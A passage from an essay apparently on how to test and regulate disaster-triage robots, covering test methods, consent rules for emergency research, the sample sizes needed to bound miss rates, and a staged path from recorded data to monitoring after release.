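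None of the ASTM suites covers triage. The tests can show that a robot will reach a casualty and that its camera is sharp enough to show a chest moving, but they do not measure whether the software counts the breaths correctly. The ramp test is also designed for robots that a person controls completely.

NIST's approach would suit at least part of triage. The apparatus could be a manikin with a moving chest, placed at a fixed distance under fixed lighting, and the metric could be the error in the reported breathing rate. The tests should include a manikin that doesn't breathe, rates just below and above START's limit, and a rate of about 50 breaths a minute. A laboratory could run hundreds of these tests in a week. Wounds are harder to standardise, because if every laboratory used the same artificial wound, makers would soon train their software to recognise it.

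### Research on people who cannot consent

A casualty who is unconscious or bleeding heavily cannot agree to take part in a study, and researchers cannot ask in advance because they do not know who will be hurt. US regulations (21 CFR 50.24) allow emergency research without consent only if the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and there is no time to reach a relative who could decide. Taking part must also offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and the study must be impracticable without the exception. Researchers must consult the community where the study will take place and announce it publicly beforehand, and an independent committee must monitor the data.

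A trial of triage robots could easily meet some of these conditions. Responders using START choose the right category only about three times in four, so a researcher can argue that current practice is unsatisfactory. Consulting the community is harder because the researchers don't know where the disaster will happen. A state ambulance service could consult people across the state, but a drone team that flies to disasters around the country would have no obvious community to consult.

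This exception doesn't fit a study in which the robot only watches and medics never see its output, because the robot cannot benefit the casualty. Researchers might instead rely on a rule in force since January 2024, which lets an ethics board waive consent for FDA-regulated studies with minimal risk. The board would have to consider the drone's noise and downdraught, as well as the privacy of people filmed while injured. A separate statute further restricts studies without consent if the US military pays for them.

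Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world testing of high-risk systems. As passed in 2024, it requires informed consent, with an exception for some police systems but none for emergency medicine. European device law has an exception for emergency patients, on conditions similar to the American ones. The 2026 amendments extended the Act's rules on real-world testing to systems inside regulated products, including medical devices, without replacing the device rules. A European researcher would therefore need to settle early which law governs the study.

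Consent limited what data teams could collect and share even in the DARPA contest, where nobody was really hurt. Under its rules, teams could collect data at DARPA's events only as part of an approved research protocol. Teams that DARPA funded needed its approval to collect any other data. Self-funded teams could not collect any other human data for the contest, even photographs of their own volunteers in injury make-up, because DARPA couldn't supervise them. It suggested they use simulation instead. Teams also agreed not to share or re-use the images they received, some of which may show faces. An outside reviewer who wanted to check a robot against those images would have to ask DARPA or the Army for them.

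Even a study with full permission may never establish which triage category was correct for each patient. A woman who survives after a medic puts a tourniquet on her leg might have lived without it, and a man labelled non-urgent might die under rubble without anyone examining his body. Researchers can ask a panel of doctors to decide from hospital records what each person needed, without showing them the robot's label. But the records take a lot of work to gather, especially when patients are spread over many hospitals, as they were after the Placentia train crash.

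### How many critical casualties a test needs

Suppose a robot assesses 60 critical casualties and labels every one of them urgent. Its true miss rate could still be about 5%. If the robot misses a share *p* of critical casualties in the long run, and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses among *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a robot's miss rate *p* is 5%, the chance that it misses none of *n* = 60 critical casualties is 4.6%. Statisticians usually rule out a miss rate only if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/60, or 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, the robot needs to assess about 300 critical casualties without a miss.

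If one casualty in five is critical, testers need about 1,500 casualties to get 300 critical ones, or about 28 courses the size of DARPA's final. If the share were 16%, as in the bombings Frykberg studied, they would need nearly 1,900 casualties.

A test can also allow a few misses if it is larger. These are the exact numbers.

| Misses allowed | Critical casualties needed to show under 5% | Critical casualties needed to show under 1% | All casualties for the 1% test, if one in five is critical |
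|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 1,495 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 2,365 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 3,140 |

A good robot is more likely to pass the larger test. One that misses only 1 critical casualty in 500 has a 55% chance of passing the 1% test with no misses allowed, and an 87% chance with two allowed. The tester has to choose the row before starting. Otherwise a maker whose robot misses someone can keep adding test casualties until the result looks acceptable.

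A program that labels everybody urgent will pass all of these tests, so the tester also needs a limit on overtriage, which is much easier to check. Of 1,500 casualties, 1,200 would not be critical, which is enough to measure the share wrongly labelled urgent to within about three percentage points.

Casualties in the same drill are not independent either. They share the light, the smoke, the make-up artist and often the same few scripts. If smoke blinds the camera, the robot may miss several people at once, and if the air is clear, ten successes may amount to little more than one success repeated. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by

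1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of critical casualties in each drill and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 60 critical casualties came from six drills of ten, and *r* is 0.1. The divisor is 1.9, so the 60 count as about 32, and the upper limit rises from 5% to about 9%. Getting the equivalent of 300 independent cases would take 57 such drills. A test with no misses can't reveal *r*, so the tester has to estimate it from other results, such as errors in breathing rate. Many small drills in different places are better than a few large ones.

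Tests should measure the robot's miss rate separately for each subgroup. If ten of the 60 critical casualties have dark skin and the robot misses none of them, its miss rate for people with dark skin could still be as high as 26%.

Showing that a robot helps takes even more people. Suppose medics without a robot undertriage 10% of critical casualties, and medics with one undertriage 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level (p < 0.05), researchers would need about 430 critical casualties in each group, or about 4,300 casualties in all if one in five is critical. Having both groups triage the same actors would reduce the number of casualties needed, but that isn't possible with real patients.

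These limits apply only to the kind of casualty tested. A perfect record on 300 actors gives no upper limit on the error rate for real people with internal bleeding.

### A path in six stages

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA sets out a sequence of tests for a triage robot. Developers could start by testing it on data and in scenes where nobody can be harmed, then test it on real patients, and let it influence care only after it has done well on them.

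| Stage | What it can establish | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether the software recognises real injuries and abnormal vital signs | More misses than the limit set beforehand, overall or in any subgroup |
| Simulation | How the system behaves when sensors fail, links drop or ambulances arrive | It treats a broken sensor as a normal reading, or leaves an outdated label in place |
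| Actor drills | Whether the whole system works on the ground and helps medics | Medics reach no more of the dying in time than medics with a plain map |
| Silent running beside medics | How the labels compare with what real patients turn out to need | Misses above the limit, or a serious miss that the makers cannot explain |
| Supervised use | Whether critical patients get treatment sooner | Critical patients wait longer, or medics stop examining people labelled non-urgent |
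| Monitoring after release | Rare errors, and changes in performance over time | A death that the label probably contributed to |

Testing with recorded data requires recordings from the robot's own instruments. Testing on hospital charts alone measures only how well the software sorts charts, as with the ARTEMIS network. An outside body should hold the test cases, because a team that runs the same cases repeatedly will gradually fit its software to them. The AI Act's data rules and the questions in the withdrawn FDA guidance both support this stage.

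A simulator can produce 10,000 casualties overnight, but the 3/*n* limit would then apply only to the robot's performance on simulated people. Developers should use simulation mainly to look for failures. They can run the same scene twice with one difference, such as a casualty's skin tone or a second medic, and check whether the ranking changes when, and only when, it should. They can also remove sensors one at a time.

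Before the drills, ASTM's tests can screen out robots that can't cross rubble or maintain a radio link. The drills themselves can follow the model of DARPA's courses if testers add the group of medics with a plain map, which DARPA's scoring lacked. Testers should randomly assign which crews get the robot on which course, so that the better crews don't all end up in the same group.

Silent running means that the robot labels real casualties while medics work without seeing the labels. Collecting enough cases from disasters would take decades, so it is sensible to start with ordinary road crashes in which several people are hurt. If an ambulance service took the robot to 500 such crashes in a year, with three casualties each, the robot would label 1,500 people. If one in five were critical, that would provide the 300 critical cases needed for a 1% limit. Because each crash adds only a few people,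 the cases would also be closer to independent than those in a drill. Road crashes would not show how the robot copes with collapsed buildings or with far too few medics.

Keeping the robot's labels from the medics creates an ethical problem, because the robot may detect a woman bleeding to death behind a wall while they are busy elsewhere. Somebody outside the rescue should therefore watch the labels and tell the medics at once if the robot reports a life-threatening injury in a person nobody has reached. The researchers can record each intervention and count the case separately. They will lose a little data, but a clean comparison doesn't justify letting someone die.

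Supervised use should begin at incidents with enough medics to examine everyone within minutes, so that a wrong "non-urgent" label does little harm. At this stage the robot should be able to raise a casualty's priority but not lower one that a medic has set. The service can then extend the robot's use to larger incidents. The AI Act's oversight rules support keeping a person in charge, but they don't specify how many people one medic can supervise, so the service should measure that in the drills.

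Makers of high-risk systems in Europe must keep a monitoring plan and collect data after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. The Act also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, normally no more than ten days for a death. Reporting depends on somebody noticing that the system may be to blame, but when a person dies waiting for help after an earthquake, the death looks like a result of the earthquake. Rescue services should therefore review every death among people the robot labelled non-urgent, without waiting for a complaint, and return the robot to silent running if the label probably contributed to the death.

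These requirements take years to meet, and in the meantime people will die whom even a mediocre robot could have helped. That is a fair criticism of any rule that holds back the whole robot until its weakest function is ready. Finding people is the function with the best evidence, and a false sighting only sends a medic on an unnecessary walk. Once a drone has passed the drills, a rescue service could use it only to map casualties, while its triage software runs without showing results to medics. Medics would still have to search areas where the map shows no casualties, since the camera may not have been able to see into them.

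A software update may fix one error and introduce another, so the old version's results on 300 critical casualties are not certain to hold for the new one. The maker should rerun the recorded cases and the simulations after every change. If any label for a critical casualty gets worse, the new version should go back to silent running while the old one stays in service.
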